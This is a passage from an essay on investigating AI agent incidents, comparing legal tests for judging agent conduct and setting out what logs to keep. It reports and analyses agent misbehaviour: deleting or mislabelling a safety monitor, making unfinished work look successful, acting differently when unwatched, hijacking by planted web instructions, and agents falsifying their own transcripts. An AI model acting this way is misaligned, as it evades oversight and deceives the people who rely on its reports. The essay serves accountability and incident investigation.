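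However, ten incidents caused by the same badly worded instruction aren't independent, so the company has to look at what varies between them. The essay suggests comparing incidents this way when an agent does something like making unfinished work look successful, because a single run may never show whether the agent was incapable or misaligned. If the behaviour becomes more common when nobody is watching, incapacity is a poor explanation.

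### Judging conduct without motive

Investigators could instead leave motive aside and ask whether the conduct met a standard. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should treat AI this way. Many laws make liability depend on what the person who caused harm knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin hold that today's AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a company might escape liability under such laws by using a program instead of an employee.

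They propose two remedies that the law already uses for people and corporations. One is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to hold the people and companies that design, maintain and use it to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. Those people and companies are liable in either case, and they shouldn't owe less care because they used a program. If a company uses a program to give advice for which a human adviser would owe clients the highest standard of care, the company owes its clients that same standard.

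A chatbot may accuse a politician of invented crimes. Under US law, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin say it makes no sense to ask this about a language model. They compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product and ask whether its developers chose the training material carefully, tested the model and added filters that reasonably reduce the risk.

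Ayres and Balkin argue that the law's reasons for considering a person's state of mind don't apply to AI agents. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant had some understanding of how threatening his messages were, because it wanted to avoid frightening other people out of lawful speech. An AI agent has no liberty to protect, and the threat of prosecution doesn't make it censor itself.

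Under their first remedy, the agent that deleted its monitor would count as having intended to end oversight because that result was foreseeable, even though it only wanted a faster program. By Ward and colleagues' definition, such an agent didn't intend to escape oversight. Under the second remedy, the question would be whether a careful company would have let an agent delete that file.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that AI systems can have intentions for legal purposes. They see legal intent as a tool for assigning responsibility, not a description of somebody's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man claimed that he had signed a contract to sell his farm as a joke, and the court held him to what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore want courts to use a set of factors to decide when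 to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Ayres and Balkin also want the law to ascribe intentions to programs, and both pairs hold people and companies responsible without making AI systems legal persons. The difference matters when the evidence about an agent's behaviour is mixed. A fixed presumption would treat all foreseeable harm as intended, while a test based on several factors could distinguish an agent that kept pursuing a harmful plan from one that caused harm by accident. That distinction is useful, but drawing it requires inferring purpose from behaviour, which is difficult.

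A more practical objection is that objective standards are of little use when nobody can trace an agent's operator and hold them responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that for two thousand years the law has dealt with non-human entities, from Roman associations to corporations and Hindu idols, through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and replaced. AI agents sometimes have no identifiable human in that position.

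Liability also mostly takes effect after the harm. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey the law. This could prevent some harm that a lawsuit would only compensate for, but a developer would still have to check that the agent obeys when it thinks nobody can tell.

A standard of reasonable care also eventually requires asking about the agent's motive. Suppose a company's agent deletes a monitor and the company restores it without asking why. If the agent deletes the monitor again, a court will ask whether the company should have expected that, which depends on what an investigation would have found the first time.

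### Three legal tests

Courts have long had to review decisions without access to the minds of the people who made them, and they require different kinds of reasons. Three of their tests differ greatly in how they would apply to an unexplained action by an AI agent.

US courts use rational-basis review for most ordinary legislation. They uphold a law if any conceivable legitimate reason could support it, even one the legislature never considered. This is close to the plausible-explanation test. Courts are this lenient partly because voters can remove legislators who make bad laws. Nothing similar restrains an AI agent, and the test would excuse nearly everything a careful saboteur did.

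The *Chenery* rule, which US courts apply to government agencies, is much stricter. According to *Chenery Unmasked*, the rule comes from a Supreme Court decision made eighty years before the paper, and it prevents courts from upholding an agency's discretionary decision on grounds the agency didn't rely on when it acted. For an AI agent, this would mean counting only the reasons recorded at the time, and not any that the agent or its developer supplied later, which would exclude many rationalisations. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that the rule is too categorical, because relying on a later rationale is sometimes sensible. That seems right for AI agents too, since it would be wasteful to undo a clearly harmless action just because the agent left no record of its reasons.

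The rule also can't guarantee that the recorded reason was the real one. Claude Mythos 5 recorded at the time that its targets were simulated, so its reason came early enough. But US courts also expect a rational connection between the facts and the decision, and Mythos 5 failed that requirement because the facts it had seen didn't support its conclusion.

*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, examines how this second requirement applies when a government agency relies on machine learning. In its hypothetical example, the US drug regulator trains a model on reports of side effects. The model predicts that drugs with a certain combination of ingredients, chemical structure and form will harm children. Nobody knows why, and past data doesn't confirm the prediction, but the model has done well in tests, so the regulator requires more testing of such drugs.

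The regulator can't explain the prediction, but it can explain how it designed, trained and tested the model. The note concludes that this would probably satisfy a court formally. But a carefully designed model can still produce an arbitrary result. Suppose the law requires the regulator to consider three factors. The model may receive data on all three but give almost all the weight to two, or rely on a forbidden factor it has inferred from the other data. The note therefore recommends more public scrutiny after a rule takes effect.

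Other legal scholars are more optimistic that explaining the system can help when nobody can explain the decision. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg (2019) concludes that information about a tool's design, function and use can serve many but not all of the purposes of an explanation. In *Algorithmic Reason-Giving, Arbitrary and Capricious Review*, Averill (2024) argues that an algorithm resembles a policy more than an individual decision. If so, good general reasons for using the algorithm may be enough.

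This is a fair way to judge a company's decision to deploy an agent, but a poor way to judge a single deletion. Good test results show that the agent usually deletes the right files. KataGo also had an excellent record, but that record didn't show that its moves were sound in the positions where the cyclic attack beat it. Someone who has lost a benefit or a file will also want to know about their own case. AUSPUBLAW (2025) says that people may worry that a link is missing between the accepted facts and what government officials did, and that requiring reasons is one response.

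The third test comes from English medical law. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive treatment because the doctor hadn't given him a drug to relax his muscles. Doctors disagreed about whether to use such drugs. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what he did, and the hospital won. The responsible body can be a minority of doctors, but a later case, *Bolitho*, added that its opinion must have a logical basis.

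To apply the *Bolam* test to the deleted monitor, an evaluator would show experienced engineers what the agent knew and ask whether they would have deleted the file. The evaluator should hide what happened next, because Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that knowing about a bad outcome would make the engineers judge the agent more harshly. The test doesn't require a reasoning trace or a theory about the agent's mind. It works less well when an agent does something no profession has experience with, or understands the problem better than the experts, as AlphaGo did with move 37.

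The tests give different answers about three versions of the deletion. In each, the user wanted a faster program and the monitor was slow:

| What happened | Rational basis | *Chenery* | *Bolam* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second monitor was still running, and the agent wrote beforehand that it was removing the slow one for speed | Clears it | Clears it | Clears it |
| A second monitor was still running, and the agent recorded no reason | Clears it | Doesn't clear it | Clears it |
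| It was the only monitor, and the agent called it an old test file after reading that it was live | Clears it | Doesn't clear it | Doesn't clear it |

The table assumes that some responsible engineers would remove a slow monitor if another was running, but none would remove the only one without asking. An agent that wanted to escape oversight could still pass all three tests in the first version, since none of them tests motive.

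The choice between them should depend on how much harm an error could do. If an action is easy to reverse, a plausible reason may be enough. *Bolam* suits ordinary professional work, where there are people who know what good practice is. For actions that could do serious and permanent harm, a company could adopt something like *Chenery* and require an adequate reason on record before the agent acts. The company can then check the reason against the facts while it can still stop the action.

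### What has to be on record

All these methods need records, which somebody has to decide to keep before anything goes wrong. A replay requires at least the full transcript and a copy of the files. Ezell and colleagues give a longer list, in three groups.

The first is the activity log, which covers everything that goes into and comes out of the model, including the developer's and user's instructions, the reasoning trace, and any web pages or other outside text. It also covers the surrounding software, such as filters, because the fault may lie there. If a planted instruction on a web page hijacked the agent, the log may be the only place where that text survives. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that manipulated text may exist only briefly and be gone after the incident. It also recommends recording how much independence the agent was designed to have and how much it had in practice,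 which an evaluator needs to know to judge whether the agent had permission.

The second group concerns the system. Investigators need the model's exact version and settings, including any random seed, and access to that version so they can run it again. A log of changes can show whether a recent update introduced the behaviour. The third group concerns tools, such as a browser or a payment service, and includes the errors they returned, the credentials the agent used, and the state of the tools before and after the action. For a shopping agent, that state might include the contents of the cart.

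Much of this material is private. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the complete one for investigators who ask. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cautions that people can sometimes recover sensitive information even from data with the names removed. It adds that the company using an agent may be unable to monitor everything users enter into the agent, and that current agents' memory systems may not be good enough to trace an incident.

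Records also have to last long enough to be checked. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. Thirty days is short for this purpose, since Anthropic took longer than that to withdraw its first explanation of the attacks on real systems. If the agents involved had been a customer's and nobody had extended the storage, the evidence against that explanation could have disappeared before anyone looked for it.

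*Beyond Predictable Paths* mentions keeping logs for at least six months. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that the company can extend if necessary for an investigation. They also suggest a longer initial period for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or making purchases through users' accounts. This seems better than one period for all agents, since the company spends more on the agents for which a wrong verdict would do the most harm.

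The company should keep some records after an agent stops running. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that one agent may be a continuation of another, or may hand work to others, so investigators may have to combine several logs. For example, an agent that deletes a monitor on Friday may be following a note that an earlier agent left on Monday. The company should also store the logs where no agent can edit them, because agents at OpenAI falsified parts of their own transcripts.
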